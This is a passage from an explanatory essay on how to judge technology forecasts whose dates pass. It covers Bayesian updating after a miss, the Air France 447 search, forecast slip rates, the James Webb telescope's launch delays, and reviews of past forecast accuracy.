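This is the same fall in confidence as for a miss with F = 0.9. The forecast "by 2020" would have come true, but the planes would have arrived before their supposed cause had had most of its effect. The calculation requires the probability for 2013 itself, so a single figure for 2020 isn't enough.

A late arrival can leave confidence in the core model higher than it was before the missed date. Suppose confidence starts at 0.8, and the core model gave a 90% chance that electric planes would enter service by 2020 and an 8% chance that they would do so in the following five years. The rival view is that airlines have almost no use for electric planes, which gives no chance of an arrival by 2020 and a 2% chance in the next five years. If no planes have arrived by the end of 2020, confidence in the core model falls to 0.29. If they then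 enter service in 2023, it rises to 0.94. It ends above 0.8 because the rival view made an arrival in those five years even less likely than the core model did.

Dorling says the same of a theory that correctly predicts an unlikely revolution and "merely gets the date wrong". One of his physics examples is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The result was wrong by a factor of two, and nobody could say why. Physicists still accepted it as strong support for the theory, because a result anywhere near that size would have been extremely improbable if the currents did not exist.

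The rise to 0.94 depends on what the rival had predicted. If the rival had instead predicted that airlines would adopt electric planes slowly, with a 40% chance of arrival in 2021–25, confidence in the core model would end at only 0.44. A forecaster also can't count a late arrival as evidence for the core model before it happens.

### The search for Flight 447

These results all depend on F, which forecasters can easily set too high. The search for an Air France airliner that crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009 shows the effect of this mistake, because searchers use the same calculation, with the chance of detecting the wreck in place of F. When they search an area and find nothing, they lower the probability that the wreck is there, and they lower it more if the chance of detection was high.

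Air France Flight 447 carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon meant to send out a signal under water. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Sonar searches later in 2009 and in 2010 also failed, and in July 2010 the French accident investigators asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck probably was. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team estimated a 90% chance that the ships' sensors would pick up a working beacon within range, and an 80% chance that a beacon would survive a crash. Allowing for the possibility that both beacons would fail together, the team put the chance of detection at 0.77. They therefore multiplied the probability of every location within range of the ships by 0.23.

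But both beacons had almost certainly failed, so the ships could not have heard them wherever the wreck was. The analysts doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed. A new search found the wreck in April 2011, after one week, in an area of high probability on that map. Welsh (2014) remarks in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found it if they had treated the area as already ruled out. Similarly, a forecaster who sets F at 1 has to drop the core model completely after a single miss, however good the model is.

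Stone and colleagues say it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and of the wreck's location together. As Stone (2014) explains in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, this would also have shown how likely the beacons were to have failed. Forecasters can likewise calculate the probability that an excuse for a missed date is true together with the probability that the core model is right. Suppose the core model for airliners has an 80% chance of being right, prompt approval has an independent 60% chance, and nothing else can delay the planes. Suppose also that there will be no planes by 2020 if the core model is wrong.

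| | Before 2020 | After the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, approval prompt | 48% | 0% |
| Model right, approval slow | 32% | 62% |
| Model wrong, approval prompt | 12% | 23% |
| Model wrong, approval slow | 8% | 15% |

Confidence in the model falls from 80% to 62%, and the probability that approval was slow rises from 40% to 77%, so the forecaster has some reason to suspect slow approval even before investigating. If approval turns out to have been slow, confidence in the model returns to 80%, because the planes could not have arrived by 2020 whether the model was right or wrong. If approval was prompt, confidence falls to zero, because slow approval is the only excuse in this example. In practice there would be others, and the fall would be smaller. The separate tests that Mayo recommends are therefore useful in the Bayesian calculation too, and they can change confidence in the model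 more than the miss itself does.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, reports that Bayesians see their method as answering the questions Lakatos left open. She disagrees, arguing that a Bayesian reconstruction does not settle which hypothesis scientists *ought* to blame. She called Dorling's exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem". Hartmann (2024) finds the label somewhat pejorative, but he too doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution. The exercise is suspicious because everyone already knows how the astronomers reacted to the Moon's motion, and anyone who picks the right starting probabilities can make that reaction come out as rational. Gershman (2019) uses a similar Bayesian framework to explain why people hold on to beliefs after contrary evidence.

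Dorling's answer is that his conclusion survives large changes in the numbers. With T at 0.9 and H at 0.99, for example, T falls to 0.75 and H to 0.165, so H still takes most of the blame. That helps with the Moon, but the starting probability can make a large difference to a missed date. With F = 0.9 and r = 0:

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
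| 0.50 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.29 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 19 | 1.9 |

An enthusiast and a sceptic can both do the calculation correctly and still disagree about whether the model is probably right, because they started with different odds. But the missed date lowers the odds by a factor of ten for each of them. An enthusiast who claims that the miss hardly matters is wrong about the strength of the evidence, which doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

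The objection is stronger against r, because "the core model is false" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. One way to avoid this problem is to compare two specific models. If one gave a 90% chance by 2020 and the other gave 30%, the miss multiplies the odds in favour of the second by seven, whatever those odds were before, though both models could still be wrong.

### If the forecaster never gave a probability

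Many forecasters give only a date, such as "by 2020", without saying how likely a delay is. After a miss, the model may still be right, and nobody can calculate exactly how much confidence in it to lose. That doesn't show that the loss should be small. Saying afterwards that there was always a good chance of delay isn't enough either, because the forecaster now knows which estimate of that chance would be convenient.

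The analysts looking for Flight 447 also revised their estimate of the chance of detection after seeing the result. Aircraft had searched for floating debris for almost six days without finding any, which seemed improbable if the search had worked as assumed. So the analysts assigned a 70% probability that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. This was reasonable, but they had no earlier claim about the aircraft to defend. A forecaster who makes the same adjustment has such a claim to defend, and should be able to point to something written before the missed date that supports the adjustment.

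Other people can still work out what a forecaster's defence of the model implies. If confidence started at 0.8 and r is zero, it stays above one half only if F was below 0.75. So a forecaster who was 80% confident and says the model is still probably right implies that, even if the model was right, there was more than a one in four chance of missing 2020. That is hard to believe if the original forecast called 2020 "certain" or "the latest possible date".

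A low F also reduces the credit the forecaster could have taken for success. Suppose r was 0.3. With F at 0.9, planes by 2020 would have raised confidence in the model from 0.8 to 0.92. With F at 0.2, they would have lowered it to 0.73, because arrival by then was more likely under the alternatives than under the model. Someone who would have presented planes in 2020 as proof of the model cannot also say that they were never likely under it.

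Sometimes the published reasoning is enough to estimate F. If the airliner forecaster's 7% was a central estimate, with growth as likely to be slower as faster, storage had about an even chance of doubling by 2020. If prompt approval had an independent 80% chance, F was about 0.4, and confidence should fall from 0.8 to about 0.7. The forecaster can then defend the core model fairly well, but must admit that "by 2020" was more likely to be wrong than right when it was written.

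## When is it reasonable to keep moving the date?

An expected date should usually move later as time passes without the technology arriving, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Suppose someone thinks a technology is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or in 2040, which makes the expected date 2035. If 2030 passes without the technology, only 2040 is left, so the expected date moves five years later under the same model. A forecaster who keeps moving the date can therefore look evasive without having made a mistake.

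Whether it is reasonable to keep moving a forecast date depends on how fast the date moves. The *slip rate* is the number of years the date moves later for each year that passes. Even without other evidence, the passing of time without the technology arriving justifies a certain slip rate, which one can calculate from the forecaster's own probabilities.

### How far should a quiet year move the date?

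Suppose 100 technologies each have a 10% chance of arriving in the coming year and an average wait of ten years. After a year, about ten have arrived, each nine years ahead of its expected date, for a total of 90 years early. If the original dates were right on average, the other 90 technologies must be 90 years late in total, so each of their expected dates should move one year later.

Suppose the average wait is still ten years but the chance of arrival in the coming year is only 2%. Of 100 technologies, two arrive that year, 18 years early in total, so the dates for the other 98 should move later by about 0.2 years each.

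For short periods, the general rule is

slip rate = hazard × mean remaining wait

An arrival today would be early by the whole of the mean remaining wait, and the hazard is the chance of such an arrival. Bradley and Gupta, in *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life*, use an equivalent identity for the lifetimes of machine components:

m′(t) = r(t)m(t) − 1

Here r is the hazard, m is the mean remaining wait and m′ is the rate at which that wait changes. The expected date is today's date plus m, so it moves at a rate of 1 + m′ years per year, which equals rm.

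| Forecast | Hazard | Mean remaining wait | Justified slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10% a year | 10 years | 1 |
| Low hazard for now | 2% a year | 10 years | 0.2 |
| Pareto distribution, after 20 quiet years | 10% a year | 20 years | 2 |

If a technology has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, a forecaster can consistently say every year that it is ten years away, as in the familiar joke about fusion power. If the forecaster expects it in ten years on average but gives it only a 2% chance of arriving in the first year, then a year without it justifies moving the expected date by only about a fifth of a year. A forecaster who moves the date by a full year needs another reason for the rest.

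The Pareto distribution in the last row has a *heavy tail*, meaning very long waits have a substantial probability. With an exponent of 2, the chance of still waiting after t years is proportional to 1/t², so a technology that has not arrived by year 20 has a one in four chance of not arriving by year 40. The hazard is 2/t and the mean remaining wait is t, so the slip rate is two years per year at any age.

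The rule also works in reverse: if a forecaster publishes only dates, it gives the yearly chance of arrival that those dates imply. Suppose the airliner forecaster had announced every year from 2010 that electric airliners were ten years away. If the date moved only because another year had passed without them, the forecaster must have thought there was a 10% chance of airliners in each coming year. But under the core model, planemakers would wait for battery storage to double, so that chance was close to zero in 2011. Another year without airliners would have justified moving the date very little, and the forecaster would have needed actual bad news about batteries, regulators or airlines to move it a full year.

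### How long can a technology stay ten years away?

If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening each year, it is coherent to keep moving the forecast date, but a long wait is improbable. The chance of 30 years in a row without the event is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the yearly chance were 1%, it would be about 74%. Thirty years without the event therefore multiply the odds in favour of the 1% rate over the 10% rate by about 17.

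A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard should move the date faster than one who knows it. Suppose annual hazards of 10% and 1% seem equally likely at the start. If the forecaster knew which was correct, the date should slip by one year for each year the technology doesn't arrive. A forecaster who is unsure starts with an expected wait of 55 years and should move the date by about three years after the first such year. One of those years accounts for the year that passed, and the other two reflect the evidence that the hazard is low. After 30 years without the technology, the expected wait has grown to 95 years.

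Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made a similar calculation for artificial intelligence, counting 56 years without it since the Dartmouth conference that began the field. If the hazard had been a constant 10% per year, the chance of waiting that long would have been 0.3%. Hazards of 1% and 0.0001% both fit the record well, so the calculation rules out high hazards but can't show which low one is right. They also point out that the result depends on the starting year.

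Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* has an even more extreme example, which *the character of prediction errors* (2013) quotes. A project expected to take 79 days is unfinished on day 79, and is then expected to take another 25 days. If it is still unfinished on day 600, it is expected to take another 1,590 days. The expected finish has moved from day 104 to day 2,190, about four days for each day that passed. Lindy's law, the idea that a thing's expected remaining life grows in proportion to its age, has the same mathematics. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a power-law distribution, of which the Pareto is the standard example, from that assumption alone.

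A fast slip is therefore reasonable for someone whose original forecast had a heavy tail. But that forecast must have given a substantial chance of a very long wait from the start. Someone who said in year 1 that the technology was "almost certainly" ten years away cannot adopt a heavy tail in year 11 and claim that only the passage of time changed the forecast.

All of this concerns the mean date, but a forecast that gives some probability to "never" has no finite mean. Forecasters can either quote the mean assuming the event eventually happens or use the median. The date distribution for the 1,000-fold example put 20% on "never" and had its median at the end of year 10. If the technology hasn't arrived by then, the median moves to about the middle of year 18, assuming the probability within each period is evenly spread. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of year 15, "never" accounts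 for two thirds of the remaining probability and becomes the median. Forecasters can therefore be justified in giving a later date, and eventually no date at all, without revising the original forecast.

### The hope function

People find these calculations difficult. Falk and colleagues used the lost-letter problem to show that confidence in a search can fall while the chance of immediate success rises. They call the first quantity long-run hope and the second short-run hope, and they asked 61 American students to estimate both.

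In one of their two problems, a tourist waits at a bus stop from 11:30 pm. There is a 60% chance that the buses are still running. If they are, one will come before midnight, with the same chance in each five-minute interval. The correct answers are:

| Time, with no bus so far | Chance of a bus before midnight | Chance in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 60% | 10% |
| 11:35 | 56% | 11% |
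| 11:45 | 43% | 14% |
| 11:55 | 20% | 20% |

If the buses are running, the expected arrival time moves from 11:45 at the start to 11:52:30 after 15 minutes, a slip rate of half a minute per minute.

None of the students gave a fully correct set of numbers for either the bus or the letter. Only 12 of the 61 got both directions right, with long-run hope falling and short-run hope rising. Each student answered two problems, and in two thirds of the answers they kept one of the probabilities fixed. Some kept long-run hope at its starting value, including one who wrote that the chance of the letter being in the desk was 80%, "and that's it!" Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points from long-run hope for every empty drawer, which makes it fall too quickly.

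Some of the students deliberately ignored the failures. They had learned that past tosses of a fair coin don't affect the next one, and they applied that lesson to the desk. But an empty drawer is evidence about where the letter is. A forecaster whose confidence in the core model never changes, however many predicted dates pass, makes the same mistake as the student who stayed at 80%.

When Falk and colleagues redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group solved the desk problem. None of that group then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure.

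If the searcher forgets which drawers are empty and may open them again, then after seven failures the chance that the letter is in the desk is still 61%, but the chance of finding it on the next try is only about 8%. For the methodical searcher, both figures are 33%. Forecasters who say that a breakthrough must be closer because so many attempts have failed are assuming a methodical search, and they should be able to say which possibilities the failures eliminated. If each year's attempts are more like opening drawers at random, failure makes both success next year and eventual success less likely.

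*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A year without visible progress is usually weak evidence about a technology, but several decades without it can be strong evidence. A forecaster might therefore overreact to the first missed date and underreact to the fifth.

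### Should anyone be able to predict the next revision?

Suppose a forecaster expects a product in 2030 and learns that its factory will open four years late. If that delays the product by four years, the forecaster should move the date to 2034 at once. A forecaster who instead moves it to 2031, then to 2032 a year later, and so on, has used only part of the information, and anyone who saw the first revision could have predicted the next.

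Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. A forecast is *weakly efficient* if its errors and revisions are uncorrelated with past revisions. He examined macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, and 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation. A revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction, as if the forecasters were absorbing the news gradually.

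At first sight, a forecaster with a constant 10% hazard fails this test, because the date moves a year later every year. But that pattern appears only while the event has not happened. There is a 90% chance that the date will move one year later and a 10% chance that the event will happen, nine years earlier than expected. The average revision is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0

Anyone who looks only at technologies that have not yet arrived will see forecast dates move later and later, even if every forecaster was rational. A fair sample has to include the technologies that arrived, particularly those that arrived earlier than forecast.

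A single series is also too short to establish an average. The forecaster with the 10% hazard has a 35% chance of making ten one-year revisions in a row, so that record alone doesn't indicate a fault. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) recommends pooling forecasts of different events when each event has only a few.

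### How much should a forecaster's probabilities move?

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* for the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as "airliners by 2030". They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p). For anyone who follows Bayes' rule from a correct starting probability, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so a person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

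Their simplest example is a bet on two heads from two coin tosses. The same arithmetic applies to a product that will go on sale only if a prototype works and regulators then approve it, each with a 50% chance:

| What happens | Chance | Stated probability of a sale | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype works, regulators approve | 25% | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Prototype works, regulators refuse | 25% | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
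| Prototype fails | 50% | 25%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 at the start to zero at the end. No single row has the average amount of movement, although the forecaster is rational in all of them. By contrast, a forecaster who swings between 25% and 75% adds 0.25 of movement with each swing and stays just as uncertain.

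Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that their forecasts moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal on average.

A single series of probabilities can be suspicious by itself if it moves an extreme amount. If a question starts at 50%, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of producing more than about 2.07 of total movement, and six swings between 20% and 80% would exceed that. But the test can't be used to show that a single series moves too little. A probability that falls by a point or two a month as a deadline approaches produces very little movement, and this may be how a rational forecaster should respond when the event hasn't happened.

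The difficulty is greater when forecasters publish an expected date instead of a probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any single series of expected values, however odd, could be very likely for some rational forecaster. For instance, a forecaster who sees a constant 1% chance of arrival each year expects to wait 100 years, and has a 90% chance of moving the date a year later ten times in a row. The small chance that the technology arrives many decades early balances those revisions. Readers need to know how widely the forecaster spread the probability over possible dates to judge the series, and also to score a whole series of forecasts.

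### The launch dates of the James Webb Space Telescope

NASA's James Webb Space Telescope has an unusually long public record of changing launch dates. In 1997 the launch was planned for 2007, but the telescope launched on 25 December 2021. In July 2018 the cartoonist Randall Munroe plotted each planned launch date against the year it was announced and drew a line through the points. The line's slope was about two thirds, according to *2014*, Explain xkcd's page on the cartoon. This slope is the slip rate, or how far the launch date moved for each year that passed.

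If the slip rate stays at two thirds, each year brings the launch a third of a year nearer. The announced date and the calendar must eventually meet, and the time this takes is

years until launch = years until the announced date / (1 − slip rate)

In mid-2018 the announced date was March 2021, about 2.75 years away. Dividing that by one third gives a little over eight years, which is why Munroe's line pointed to late 2026. At a slip rate of one, the launch would have stayed 2.75 years away indefinitely, and at a higher rate it would have moved further away.

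The telescope was launched five years earlier than the line suggested, because the slip rate was far from steady:

| Period | Change in the planned launch date | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2005 | 2007 to 2013 | 0.75 |
| 2005–2011 | 2013 to 2018 | 0.8 |
| 2011–October 2017 | 2018 to early 2019 | 0.2 or less |
| October 2017–June 2018 | early 2019 to March 2021 | about 3 |
| June 2018–December 2021 | March 2021 to December 2021 | 0.2 |

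NASA Watch's *two ways of looking at webb space telescope delays* includes a recollection of a similar chart for the Hubble telescope, seen on an office door at Berkeley shortly before Hubble's launch. The straight line gave a launch date much later than the advertised one, and a curve fitted to the same points never reached a launch. A slip rate below one is a sign that a project is getting closer to completion, but a poor guide to when it will finish.

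The passing of time without a launch cannot by itself explain most of the Webb telescope's delays. In 2005 the planned launch was eight years away, and there was no chance that NASA would launch the unbuilt telescope in 2006. Another year without a launch was therefore no reason to move the date. NASA needed a specific reason for each delay, and it often had one. In March 2018, for example, it postponed the launch after the sunshield tore during a practice deployment. But if the reasons for changing a date nearly always make it later, the original dates were probably too early.

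The dates were also optimistic targets rather than average forecasts. In early 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, reported in *James Webb Space Telescope* that the project's own analysis had found the March 2021 launch date unlikely. *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope may miss March 2021 launch* gives the chance of meeting that date as only 12%. If NASA announces a date with a 12% chance of success, people should expect it to announce a later one. Nordhaus's test would then detect the optimism of the targets even if the engineers' private forecasts were excellent.

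Comparing Webb with other projects can help show whether it was merely unlucky. In its 2019 review of NASA's major projects, GAO found an average launch delay of about 13 months, the longest since its annual reports began in 2009. But GAO attributed the worsening largely to Webb, so the average partly reflects Webb's own delays.

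## What do reviews of past technology forecasts show about errors of date?

Researchers who grade large collections of old technology forecasts usually find that fewer than half came true on time. One review of 435 long-range forecasts gives enough detail to show how the failed ones went wrong. In about a third of the failures, the event happened too early or too late to count, and in the rest, the reviewers found no year in which it had happened.

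### How reviewers decide that a forecast succeeded

Two of the main reviews come from the same American consulting firm, now called Bryce. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Its sample was 310 forecasts, and a 2012 extension covered 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) then applied the firm's method to forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy paid for this work and chose the documents, which date from 1964 to 2000 and cover subjects such as population and the economy as well as technology.

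Both reviews allowed an error, in either direction, of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A 1990 forecast that an event would happen in 2000 counted as a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

Other reviewers used looser rules. Albright (*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, 2002) asked eight judges to rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 in their 1967 book, *The Year 2000*. Kott and Perconti (*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 2018) took 81 forecasts about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel, and Army scientists scored each one from 0 to 1. They also describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), who reviewed 18 predictions about mental health care from 1981.

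Japan's government has surveyed experts on future technology since 1970 using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how the forecasts from the first five surveys had turned out about 20 years after each survey.

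| Review | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423, after removing 12 extreme cases | The same | 36% |
| Albright | 100 | Good average rating from the judges; any year up to 2000 | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | System available anywhere in the world by 2020; partial credit | 76% on average |
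| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 | Event happened, or failed to happen, as predicted within 30 years | 72% |
| Institute for Future Engineering | Topics from five surveys | Realised by the time of grading, whatever the forecast date | 10–28% fully, 64–84% if partial cases count |

These results vary partly because the reviews scored forecasts by different rules. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that an army would have a certain robot in 2020, and the robot was on sale by 2005. Kott and Perconti would give this forecast full marks. It would fail under the 30% rule, because the robot came 15 years early and the rule allows only seven and a half.

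Kott and Perconti also tried a more generous measure, which counted a forecast as right if researchers had made significant progress in the predicted direction and were still investing in it. By that measure, 89% of the forecasts were right. In *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, Yokoo and Okuwada (2012) similarly defend the Japanese surveys as a source of ideas about where technology is heading. That may be what a research manager needs, but grading a forecast only on its direction cannot show whether its date was wrong.

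### How many misses were late, and how many never happened?

Mullins does not publish this split, but her figures allow one to work it out:

| Outcome | Forecasts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Happened inside the allowed years | 152 | – |
| Happened, but outside the allowed years | 96 | 34% |
| No year of occurrence found | 187 | 66% |

The 96 include the 12 extreme cases, in which the forecast date was wrong by more than 23 years. Nine of those events came early and three came late. Late events therefore make up at most 31% of the failures, which would require all of the other 84 to be late. If half of the 84 were late, the share would be about 16%.

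Five of the nine very early events had already happened when the forecaster wrote. A 1964 study from RAND, the American research institute, predicted that soldiers would be using a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942. Mullins's team suspected that it had misunderstood such forecasts. If so, the error was in the wording, not in the date or the model.

Some of the 187 may still happen, though many of these forecasts were for 2000, so an event that had not happened by 2018 was already 18 years late. If a forecast wrongly said that something would stay the same, the team did not look for a year. Fewer than a third of the 435 forecasts were about technology, so the split may be different for technology alone. The success rate was similar, though, with 37% of technology forecasts succeeding, about the same as in the whole sample.

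Albright's judges could have given a more direct answer, because his scale had separate ratings for late and wrong. As Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains, the judges chose among five ratings:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet", a prediction that might still come true
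4. "Oops", a prediction that was just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Averaging the ratings hides much of the distinction between late forecasts and wrong ones. If four judges say "Okay" and four say "Oops", the average is 3, the same as if all eight had said "Not Yet". The judges disagreed a good deal about how many of the innovations had occurred. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the forecasts rated least accurate.

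Kahn and Wiener also recorded their confidence unusually clearly. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but notes that they gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five", to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Those odds mean probabilities between 17% and 83%, so everything on the first list should have been above 83%. About 45% of the first list came true. Even if every failed forecast was only late, they had greatly underestimated the chance of delay.

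In Japan, the most common result was neither success nor failure:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The surveys looked up to 30 years ahead, so after 20 years some of the unrealised topics were probably not yet due. The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, but these figures can't show whether the experts got worse or the topics got harder.

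### Are experts better on "whether" and trends better on "when"?

Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts included the largest number of events that eventually happened, but that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, produced the most accurate forecasts overall. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This is plausible because an engineer may know which projects are feasible without knowing how long they will take, while a trend line includes a rate of change.

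If it were generally true, an expert whose date has passed would have a fairly good case for blaming the timing. But the figures in Mullins's later review go the other way. Leaving out the 12 extreme cases, they are:

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | On time, among events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 53% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 63% |
| Computer and economic models | 108 | 58% | 65% |
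| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 60% |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 73% |

Forecasts based on quantitative trends again did best on dates, and expert forecasts did worst on both questions. When an event that experts had forecast happened, their date was wrong by ten years on average, compared with about five for quantitative trends.

Both results are weak evidence about experts in general, because all but one of the expert forecasts that Mullins checked came from the 1964 RAND study. Half of the quantitative forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. A growing city will eventually pass almost any figure slightly above its present size, so only the date of such a forecast is in doubt. Comparing methods in this sample therefore also means comparing subjects. Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that very few studies of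 past forecasts were designed in a way that could show which factors made forecasts accurate.

The Delphi studies of health care are smaller, but they asked the same people both whether and when the same events would happen. In Parente and Anderson-Parente's study, participants predicted that nine of 18 developments would happen within 30 years and nine would not, and 13 of these predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) revisited 31 scenarios that 50 practitioners had considered in 1987. The practitioners were right about whether an event would happen around 80% of the time, though they said yes too often. Their dates were within one to five years of the actual ones. This fits Fye and colleagues' conclusion about "whether"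 better than Mullins's figures do, but the practitioners were forecasting their own profession, whose direction they could influence.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and specific expertise made none. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

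Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. Wise's results ranged from 18% right for housing to 78% for new materials, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy of 0.87 for military information technology and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, against less than half in the other fields. Albright attributes this to the fact that computing power was already rising steadily and its cost falling in 1967, and both trends continued. A forecaster in such a field has a core model that is likely to hold, and mostly has to get the rate of change right.

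*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of computer models instead of published forecasts. Each model made 2,393 predictions of the chance that a technical capability would advance in a given year, from 2005 to 2023. One version used only four measures of past advances. Another added 20 indicators of the products on the market, and in most years it was worse at picking out the capabilities that advanced. Its high probabilities were usually too high. Adding information about possible causes, at least in this form, did not improve predictions of timing.

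### Do dates err equally in both directions?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated how long an event would take to occur as often as they underestimated it. Mullins reached the same conclusion for long-range forecasts. In her sample, the events that happened occurred on average about one year earlier than forecast, and those predicted by experts occurred about six years earlier.

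Reviewers can measure a date error only for an event that has happened. Suppose 100 forecasters each predict an event for 2000. By 2018, 40 of the events have happened early, 40 have happened late, and 20 have not happened. A reviewer who measures the date errors will find as many early events as late ones, although 60 of the 100 forecasts were too optimistic. Mullins's calculation leaves out the 187 forecasts for which her team found no year in which the event happened. If any of those events happen after 2018, nearly all of them will be late.

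Counting only the technologies that have not yet arrived creates the opposite bias. The reviews show that technologies often arrive earlier than forecast, so forecasters are not always too hopeful. But they don't show that a forecaster whose date has just passed should expect early and late errors to balance, because that technology can no longer arrive early.

For *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to assess their own predictions in hindsight. The forecasts proved too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

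### Are longer forecasts less accurate?

The two Bryce reviews differ on whether longer-range forecasts succeed less often. In the first, the success rate fell from 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones. In the second, it hardly changed (34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 37% beyond 20 years).

The samples differ in subject and time horizon. Fye and colleagues graded only technology forecasts and removed those looking more than 20 years ahead as outliers. Mullins included a great many forecasts about population, which changes slowly. Her sample has no forecasts looking less than ten years ahead, so it can't show whether accuracy drops between year 3 and year 15.

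The 30% rule also makes long forecasts easier to get right, because the allowed error grows with the length of the forecast. Mullins calculates how often a blind guess would succeed if the event were equally likely to fall in any of 59 years:

| Length of forecast | Allowed error | Success rate of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 years either way | 12% |
| 20 years | 6 years either way | 22% |
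| 30 years | 9 years either way | 32% |

Real forecasters beat the guess by 22 percentage points at ten years. Beyond 20 years, the guess succeeds 23% to 38% of the time, depending on the forecast's length, so forecasters' actual success rate of 37% beats it by at most 14 points and possibly not at all. Skill can therefore decline even when the success rate stays level. Forecasts can also become less useful, since an error of nine years matters to a company planning a factory even if the forecast was a long one.

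The blind guess is only a rough standard because it assumes that every event happens within the 59 years, which makes guessing look easier than it is. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the review, does not find this baseline convincing. Mullins's conclusion that all the methods beat guessing is also too strong. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, below the 21% she calculates for a guess across all lengths. She tested only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, and 58 forecasts were too few to show that it was.

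In the first review, by contrast, success fell even though the allowed error grew, so the decline is harder to dismiss. Kott and Perconti present their 76% as evidence that forecasts of 20 to 30 years can be accurate, but they counted a forecast as correct if the technology arrived at any time up to 2020. Their result shows that experts can often name technologies that will exist within a generation, but it is little evidence of how well those experts could have predicted the dates.

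### Which forecasts do reviewers leave out?

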